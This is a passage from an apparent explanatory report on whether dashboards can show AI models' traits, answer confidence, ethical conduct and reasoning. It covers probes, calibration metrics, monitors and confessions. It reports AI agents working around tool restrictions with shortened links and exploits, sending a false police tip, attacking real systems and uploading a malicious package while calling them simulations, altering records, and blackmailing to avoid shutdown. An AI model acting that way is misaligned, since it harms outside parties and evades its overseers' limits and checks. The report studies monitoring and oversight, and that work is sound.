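A developer could get around this by passing a Claude conversation through Llama and displaying the readings from Llama. The panel would look the same, but it would show how Llama processes the conversation, not how Claude did. Vectors built for one model also can't simply be moved to another. Karny and colleagues say theirs apply only to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a company would need to rebuild and recheck its readings whenever it replaced the model behind a chatbot.

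The companies can take these readings themselves. Google already uses probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. The probes add very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Google doesn't use them to give users information about the model.

If a company showed such readings, users would have to trust that they were accurate. Karny and colleagues warn that a chatbot provider could slightly lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its product look safer. With an open-weight model, anyone with the right skills and hardware could recompute the score and compare it with the display. With a closed model, only the company or an auditor it had given access to the activations could do so.

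## Can a dashboard show how likely an answer is to be right?

A dashboard can show how likely an answer is to be right if the question has a checkable answer and the designers have tested the confidence figure on similar questions. Many current figures prove inaccurate when tested, usually because they are too high. In experiments, even accurate figures have done little to improve people's decisions, mostly because participants had no better answer to use when the figure was low.

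### Where the number comes from

A developer can get a figure like the "Confidence: 85%" in the restaurant example from the model's token probabilities, a percentage the model writes, agreement among repeated answers, or a probe.

Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write an answer. For a multiple-choice question, the software reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and scales them to add up to 1. Free text is harder because the model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer. So for trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

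Token probabilities are less informative when a model reasons before answering. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually settled on an answer and is almost certain to repeat it, right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this inflated the probabilities.

A stated percentage is easier to get, since the developer only has to ask the model for one. This works even with closed models, whose APIs often don't return token probabilities. But *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that the number may partly reflect the wording of the request.

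To measure agreement, the software asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If eight of ten answers mean the same thing, agreement is 80%. Agreement measures how consistent the model is, so a mistake it makes every time will score 100%. Asking repeatedly also takes several times as much computing as asking once.

A probe estimates from a model's activations whether its answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activations contained a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that this signal was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Steering the stated confidence to match the signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

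### How to test the number

The basic test is to collect many answers, group them by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |

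The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, *N* is the total, *c*ₖ is the group's average confidence and *a*ₖ is the share that are right. The example gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13, so confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average. The result depends partly on how the researcher divides the answers into groups, and it doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low.

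ECE also doesn't show whether the figure separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example above scores only 0.59, because 15 of the 37 wrong answers carry the highest label.

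A figure can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Damani and colleagues compared several figures for the same answers by a small model, which had to answer questions by combining facts from different paragraphs:

| Source of the figure | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 |

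The probe's confidence estimates came closest to the actual share of correct answers, but they hardly helped to identify the wrong ones. Token probabilities were far too high but were best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.38, so a designer can't assume that a confidence estimate tested on one kind of question will be reliable on another.

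If confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well, filtering out errors also removes many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has well-calibrated confidence scores. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would mean discarding more than half of the right ones. The paper also cites an average AUROC, a measure of this separation, of 0.79 for a method based on agreement among answers.

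### How well current models do

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had each state a probability that its answer was right. The questions included spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from famous books, and facts the models could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% therefore costs 0.81, while a wrong answer at 30% costs 0.09.

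Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking an option at random and always stating 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

The two best models looked much worse on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives calibration errors for February 2026 of 46 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that human reviewers considered only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly. This selects questions that seem easier to a model than they are, so the errors are probably larger than they would be in everyday use. But a user with a very hard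 question couldn't tell that the confidence figure was less reliable.

A more recent model was also far too confident about research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 valid problems, but it solved nine.

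| Estimated chance of success | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The estimates still helped rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71, though nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. Because the model picked problems it expected to solve, the list probably favored those where it had overestimated its chances. The model also made these forecasts before it started work, which is a different task from judging a finished answer.

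Confidence figures can also fail to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. For some of these models, a dashboard that sent low-confidence guesses to a human reviewer would have sent the better guesses and let the worse ones through. This was one narrow task, but it shows why designers need to test confidence figures on the task the dashboard will be used for.

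Models can also express doubt by declining to answer, and some have become much better at this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model doesn't get right where it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The lowest rate in late 2026 is 4%, for a version of Gemini 4. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The questions have changed since, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop.

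A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer almost every question. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. So even the most knowledgeable model often guesses when it could decline to answer.

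### What training does to confidence

Companies train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. This second stage tends to make models more accurate but less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after it. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose by about 5 percentage points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 0.16. ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

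The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. When they stated their confidence as a percentage, the average difference was 18 percentage points. A developer can therefore present the answer as the user's before asking the model how likely it is to be right, which improved calibration in most of the tests.

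Training for reasoning can also make models more confident. It often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wild guess never earns less than "I don't know" and might earn more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks likewise give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their model stated a probability *q* with each answer, and they subtracted the Brier penalty:

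reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The reward is 0.99 for a right answer at 90% confidence, −0.81 for a wrong one at 90%, −0.04 for a wrong one at 20%, and 0 for a wrong one at 0%. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states exactly *p*, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which increases with *p*. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, rather than a deliberately wrong one with a stated confidence of 0%.

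With this reward, ECE on the questions used for training was 0.03, against 0.37 for the ordinary reward, and accuracy was almost the same (62% and 63%). On other kinds of questions, ECE was 0.21, against 0.46 for the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the base model. The model had only 7 billion weights. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models could exploit badly designed confidence rewards and that they lost accuracy, mainly on harder questions.

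### What people do with confidence figures

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 people could judge a model's answers without seeing a confidence figure. Participants read a model's answer and explanation for each of 40 questions and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60 and were generally too high on multiple-choice questions.

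When the researchers varied the explanations, participants gave lower estimates if one began "I am not sure" than if it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates for longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the restaurant example, a longer assessment could seem more reliable than a shorter one even if it were no better.

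Matching the wording of an answer to the model's internal confidence helped people estimate more accurately how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to match. But participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognize a doubtful answer but did not know enough to choose a better one.

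Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found much the same with an older kind of AI. They showed 72 participants details from census records, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and asked whether the person in each record earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, in a message such as "The model's prediction is correct 8 times out of 10". All participants earned 5 cents for each correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

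Showing participants the AI's confidence calibrated their trust in it. Those who saw the confidence figures switched to the AI's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others switched at about the same rate whatever its confidence. The figures were accurate, but showing them did not make participants' final predictions more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the people and the AI found the same cases difficult. When the AI was confident, participants had usually reached the same prediction already, so they had little to gain by switching. When the AI was unsure, participants were even less likely than the AI to be right. If the AI has a 55% chance of being right and a participant has a 50% chance, the participant would still do better to use the AI's prediction. Some participants also knew the marital status of the person they were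 making a prediction about, which their version of the AI did not use, but this made no significant difference.

Participants could not look anything up in either experiment. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people links and a web search while they answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

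None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without uncertainty information and 62–65% with it. Scores for individual words made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, up from 67%). Scores for reasoning steps made them check less (web searches fell from 34% to 25%). The score for the whole answer seems to have helped people choose which answers to check, since they reported searching on about half of the questions the AI got wrong and about 40% of those it got right. Their final answers still didn't improve. The questions were hard even with a search engine, and the researchers note that models' uncertainty scores often remain low when their answers are wrong.

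### Showing ten answers instead of one

A dashboard can also show users how much a model's answers vary. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman tested this in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) with 19 people at a university, most of them graduate students. Each participant considered one of four questions and saw GPT-4's responses in three formats: a single response, ten responses, and ten responses with similar passages highlighted in matching colors. The questions were who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, which of three girls has an older brother, and how to balance work and life. After each format, participants filled in questionnaires about trust, workload and how human the system seemed.

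Swoopes and colleagues found no significant effect on trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With only 19 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers suspect that some people did not read all ten responses closely. They also measured reported trust but not whether participants reached the right answer.

In interviews, many participants treated agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy. One said "I wouldn't even check Google" if the main answer was always the same. Another, who saw conflicting answers to the logic puzzle, concluded that the model had no idea. But one participant thought that varied responses to the lightbulb question showed how much the model knew.

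The logic puzzle shows the danger of relying on agreement. Keira is the oldest child in her family, so she can't have an older brother. Eight of the ten responses shown without highlighting still began by naming her, though some later contradicted themselves. Software that counted only the opening statements would have reported 80% agreement on a wrong answer. A user who read the responses could have noticed the contradictions.

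### When a low number helps

A low number helps only if the user can do something about it, such as looking up the fact, asking someone who knows, or putting off the decision. Checking is worthwhile when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the burden of checking, or (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the answer is right, *L* is the loss a mistake would cause, and *c* is the time, effort or money a reliable check would take, in the same units as *L*.

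Suppose the chatbot puts the restaurant's rent at $4,000 a month with 85% confidence. A wrong figure could cost the user $2,000, while calling the landlord to check would take $20 worth of time. The expected loss from not checking is 0.15 × $2,000 = $300, so the user should call. Even at 98% confidence, the expected loss would be $40, still more than the cost of the call. A dashboard that colored every figure above 80% green would discourage the user from checking.

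If the confidence figures are too high but still rank answers well, a user with time to check only three claims could check the three with the lowest figures. Mathematicians could also use a model's estimates to choose problems. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, but only 5 of the other 70.

The advice to invest is harder to label with a confidence figure. It may not be clear for years whether the advice was right, and even then a good decision can turn out badly. Without a large set of similar advice and known outcomes, nobody can test whether advice labelled "Confidence: 85%" is right about 85% of the time. A dashboard would do better to show confidence figures for claims the user can check, such as the rent, but not for the recommendation.

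## Can a dashboard show whether a system is behaving ethically?

A dashboard can show fairly reliably what a system did, and can sometimes show that an action broke a specific rule. Methods for showing whether a system is honest are much weaker. Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether the system's conduct was ethical, because someone has to choose the standard for judging it.

### What a record of conduct can show

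A record of an agent's conduct lists the actions it took, the tools it used, the restrictions it ran into and the requests it refused. The software around the model writes this list, so the record does not depend on the model's own account. Other people can often check the entries too. For example, if the record shows that the agent submitted a form to a website, the website's owner can look for the form.

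In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and data about the robot's internal status. After an accident, investigators could use the data to work out what the robot did and why, and then who was responsible. The recorder itself does not judge whether the robot behaved ethically. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, who set out to try such a recorder in social robots, describe its data as one part of a wider investigation.

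*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard that covers chatbots as well as robots. The engineering association IEEE has since published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021. The draft rates a system's transparency from 0 to 5 separately for five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level above 0 is a requirement that a system either demonstrably meets or does not. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the levels as ranging from minimally acceptable to stringent.

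The separate ratings matter for a dashboard because a list of 10,000 actions could be excellent for an investigator but useless to a user. The draft counts information as transparent only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behavior, and in a form meaningful to the recipient.

### How late a record can be read

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows what such records can reveal. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that these actions had done very little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that in most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given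 and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A dashboard could make this pattern easy to see by showing "Page blocked" followed by "Same page opened through a shortened link". A user who saw only the finished answer would have no reason to suspect anything.

In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. The site contained no description of the perpetrator.

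The police learned about the tip on October 7, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Nobody had recognized it as the work of an AI. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A live display might not have helped, since this was an automated test with no user watching. Users of ordinary agents may not be watching either. In a separate set of incidents that Anthropic examined in September 2026, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A display for long tasks therefore needs to alert the user to certain actions, such as sending a form to a public authority, or ask for permission first.

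Those incidents also show that a search can miss cases. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered some it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

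METR is now doing its own investigation, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff. Outsiders normally lack this access, so they have to trust the company's claim that it searched well.

A record can also be incomplete or altered. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. The software that writes the log should therefore store it where the agent cannot change it. The company running the model can also leave things out. Willison (2026) quoted a June announcement in which Anthropic said that some safeguards in Claude Fable 5 would not be visible to users. The system would make its help less effective, for example by modifying the prompt, instead of refusing or switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A developer's log would contain an ordinary answer with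 no sign of the restriction.

### Checking conduct against a written policy

A policy check compares the record with a set of rules. Ordinary software can look for actions forbidden by a clear rule, such as "make no purchases", but a classifier or a second language model has to judge whether an action breaks a vaguer rule, such as "do nothing destructive".

The false tip shows how a check can fail even when the record is accurate. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but they did not prohibit filling in forms. A false tip can be sent without breaking any of the first four rules. Whether it counts as destructive is a judgment call, and a lenient checker could have displayed "No policy violations detected" just after Claude sent it.

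Anthropic tested several monitors on the three cybersecurity incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, and the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse for cyberattacks would have blocked all three. The classifiers in the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have blocked two.

A newer kind of monitor, which reads reasoning traces afterwards, would have missed the most serious case. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The monitor concluded that nobody was being harmed because the model had repeatedly written in its trace that it was in a simulation.

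Three incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate, especially since Anthropic already knew what the monitors needed to find. A test of only attacks also cannot measure how often a monitor would stop legitimate work. But the failure suggests that a policy check should not let the model's explanation excuse its actions, because the upload to PyPI was in the record regardless of what the model wrote about it.

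### Asking the system to report its own misbehavior

A dashboard could also ask the model whether it broke any rules. OpenAI researchers tried to make such reports more honest in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025). They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and stating whether it had followed them. Another model scored the confession only for honesty. This score did not affect the reward for the answer, so GPT-5 Thinking had no incentive to hide a broken rule to make its answer look better.

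In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed is higher. For example, if a model broke its instructions in 200 of 1,000 cases and failed to confess in 44 of those 200, it would have left 22% of its misbehavior unconfessed. A model also cannot confess to a mistake it does not detect.

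Self-reports can also produce false alarms. For example, the models in Mehta's study reported hints that were not there. Designers therefore need to test self-reports on good conduct as well as bad.

Anthropic has studied the more basic question of whether a model can detect what is happening in its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted a pattern representing a known concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and almost never reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. The model's report of an injected thought was therefore informative, but its failure to report one was not. The concepts were planted and harmless, so a model may be better or worse at noticing its own misconduct.

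Even a clear statement from the model can mislead experts. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on "what Claude said it believed". By then, its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

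The researchers also showed the model's tool outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. Without the earlier conversation, these copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. This suggests that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue the task.

Asking follow-up questions helped only a little. Mythos 5's answers were inconsistent, and it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see them. This is a problem for a dashboard, which exists to show the answers to someone.

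An admission is still worth displaying when the user can check it. If a coding agent writes "I did not run the tests", the user should be able to check the log to see whether that is true. An agent's claim that it has nothing to admit deserves much less weight.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe uses a model's internal activations, so it does not depend on the model admitting deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained such probes on Llama 3.3 70B. For some of the training examples, they instructed the model to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test.

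The researchers set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. At that setting it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, but they still considered its performance too weak for a robust defense. The probe sometimes responded to text about deception rather than to deception by the model, so the false alarm rate could be higher for a user writing a crime novel.

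The meaning of such a probe's output may also change during a long conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues found for a probe meant to identify factual answers. The Mythos 5 case is less encouraging than the tests. A dashboard indicator would have to produce a result in seconds, whereas Anthropic had full access to the model's activations and months to study the incident. Even so, its analysis only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state.

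### How often a warning light would be right

A detector that catches most bad responses can still be wrong nearly every time it gives a warning. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, and the detector catches 95% of the bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of a million responses, the results would be:

| | Bad | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
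| Not flagged | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 warnings, or 1.9%, are correct. Most are false because there are 999 acceptable responses for every bad one. Someone who reads 20 responses a day would get a false warning about once a day but a bad response only about once every 50 days, so they would probably learn to ignore the light.

If *r* is the share of responses that are bad, *d* is the share of bad responses the detector catches, and *f* is the share of acceptable ones it wrongly flags, then

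share of warnings that are right = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the rate Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose, 8.7% of the warnings would be right. For half the warnings to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,050 acceptable responses.

Some kinds of misconduct seem to be much rarer than one in 1,000. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than two in a million completions. This counts only the cases that Anthropic's monitoring found, so the true rate may be higher. At two in a million, the detector in the example would produce about 25,000 false warnings for every correct one.

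A company could still use the warnings to choose responses for a slower check, because in the original example a flagged response is almost 19 times as likely to be bad as an average one. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 900 bad responses and 2,500 acceptable ones, so 27% of the remaining warnings would be correct. The two checks would probably share some mistakes, though, because both could misclassify the same dark joke.

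A green light is even easier to misread. In the example, an unflagged response is acceptable 99.995% of the time, but mostly because bad responses are rare. A light that was always green would be right 99.9% of the time. Before trusting a green light, a user would need to know how many bad responses the detector misses and what kind of test that figure comes from.

### Who decides which traits are good?

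Even if a dashboard's readings were accurate, its designers would have to decide which traits to present as good or bad. The 2026 panel by Karny and colleagues colors desirable traits green (empathetic, respectful), potentially harmful ones red (toxic, sycophantic, romantic) and neutral ones gray (robotic, sophisticated).

The researchers chose the traits mainly for their relevance to psychological safety, especially with companion chatbots, citing documented cases where a chatbot's romantic or sycophantic behavior contributed to harm. Romantic replies to someone who has just written that they feel lonely may well deserve a warning. But the dashboard would also show red when an adult asks for help with a love story and the chatbot does as asked.

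Marking empathy in green is also debatable. In their 2025 paper, Karny and colleagues themselves cited research showing that models trained to be warm and empathetic were less reliable and made more errors. That version of the panel included "encouraging" among the traits a user might want, but encouragement could be the problem for the user who is thinking of investing in a friend's restaurant.

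The trait names also contain judgments. The 2026 panel puts "honest" opposite "sycophantic", so a low sycophancy score appears as honesty. A chatbot that bluntly made up a figure for the restaurant's rent would not be flattering anyone, but few people would call it honest. The 2025 version had a separate measure for making things up, but the 2026 panel omits it.

Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it rated the three incidents on a scale from red to green, and it called the result a "subjective assessment". Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. It still received green in one cell because it accepted that its target was real, although it assumed the target was part of the exercise. An internal research model received green for showing some concern about real-world effects because it stopped once it realized where it was. When researchers restarted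 it from other points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

Anthropic wrote a reason beside each color, so readers can see what the green cells refer to and disagree with them. If a dashboard showed only the colors, a user might take green to mean the model had behaved well.

A single ethical score would hide even more. Suppose a designer calculates it by subtracting a reply's sycophancy score from its empathy score. A warm, flattering reply with 0.8 for empathy and 0.6 for sycophancy gets 0.2, and so does a cooler, franker one with 0.3 and 0.1. The user with the restaurant question would want to know which they had received. Averages can also hide a serious act among many harmless ones. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and one of them is a false tip to the police, its compliance rate is 99.9%.

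Designers could let users set some of the limits. A user can reasonably decide how warm or formal a chatbot should be. But users should not be able to switch off every rule, because some rules protect other people, such as the Philadelphia police and the families of murder victims, who were not using Claude.

### Badges based on test results

A badge such as "Passed safety evaluation" describes how a model behaved in tests, not what it is doing in the current conversation. Its value depends on whether good behavior in the tests carries over to other situations.

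*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. It describes tests built on fictional dilemmas like those in which earlier models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it, but not their behavior in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better and reduced the model's own misbehavior on one such test to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma itself.

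A good score can therefore come from training that changed little else. A badge would be more convincing if people outside the training team had chosen test situations unlike those used in training. Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

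Tests can also leave out the situation that matters. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that its models might behave as they did in the cybersecurity incidents. It had never tested them on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

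A badge would have to turn these rates into a pass or a fail. The newer models did much better, but most people would not call a 30% rate safe. The result is also hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, or they might wrongly conclude that a real system was simulated, as Mythos 5 had.

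A product may behave differently from the tested model because its developer has added instructions. Karny and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small changes to such instructions can cause unwanted behavior. The same instructions can also affect different versions of a model differently. A badge should at least show the model version, the test, the date and the result, and whether the test included the developer's instructions. A result such as "Gave dangerous medical advice in 3 of 500 test conversations" is clearer to users than a green tick, though less attractive.

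### Why a public standard can still help

Despite these problems, a company that displays a system's ethical status has to state what it counts as acceptable. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, but they found that such documents defined it vaguely and in different ways. A specific promise on a dashboard is easier to test than a general principle. If a company promises on its dashboard that an agent will ask before submitting a form, and the log shows that the agent submitted one without asking, the user can cite the broken promise in a complaint.

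A company could respond by adopting rules so weak that its system never breaks them, but people can criticize weak rules if they can read them. Because Anthropic described the instructions it had given Claude Haiku 4.5, outsiders could see that the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. If Anthropic had said only that Claude had followed its rules, outsiders would not have known that a rule was missing.

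Users can check some of the most useful rules without a probe or score. Suppose the dashboard states, "The assistant will mention serious financial risks even when you sound enthusiastic," but the chatbot praises the friend's restaurant without mentioning that the user could lose their savings. The user can compare the rule with the conversation and complain. For this to work, the dashboard should save the conversation with the version of the rule that applied at the time, and tell the user where to complain.

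## Does seeing the reasoning help people judge answers?

Seeing a model's reasoning tends to make people trust its answers more, but it has not consistently helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing people sources or counterarguments to the answer looks more promising, although the evidence is still limited.

Bansal and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations made people agree more often with an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). In a later study by researchers at Delft University of Technology, people over-relied on an AI's advice whether a dashboard or a chatbot explained it.

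Seeing a language model's reasoning could make it harder for people to judge its answers, because the model can write a fluent case for almost any answer. It could also help, because readers can check the written steps for errors, such as a wrong figure for a restaurant's rent.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

A useful experiment measures how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. If an explanation raises both rates by 10 percentage points, people have become more willing to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. They have become better at this if acceptance rises only for right answers.

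Suppose people accept right answers at a rate *a* and wrong answers at a rate *b*, and the AI is right a share *s* of the time. Then

share of correct judgments = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*)

For example, if the AI is right half the time, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, they judge 60% of its answers correctly (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4).

Acceptance rates include people who would have given the same answer without the AI. Researchers can avoid this by asking participants for their own answer first. They can then count how often people with a wrong answer switch to the AI's correct one, and how often people with a correct answer keep it when the AI's advice is wrong.

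### Five ways to present the same answer

Palod and colleagues compared five displays, each shown to 25 people. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but could not easily solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw eight math, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

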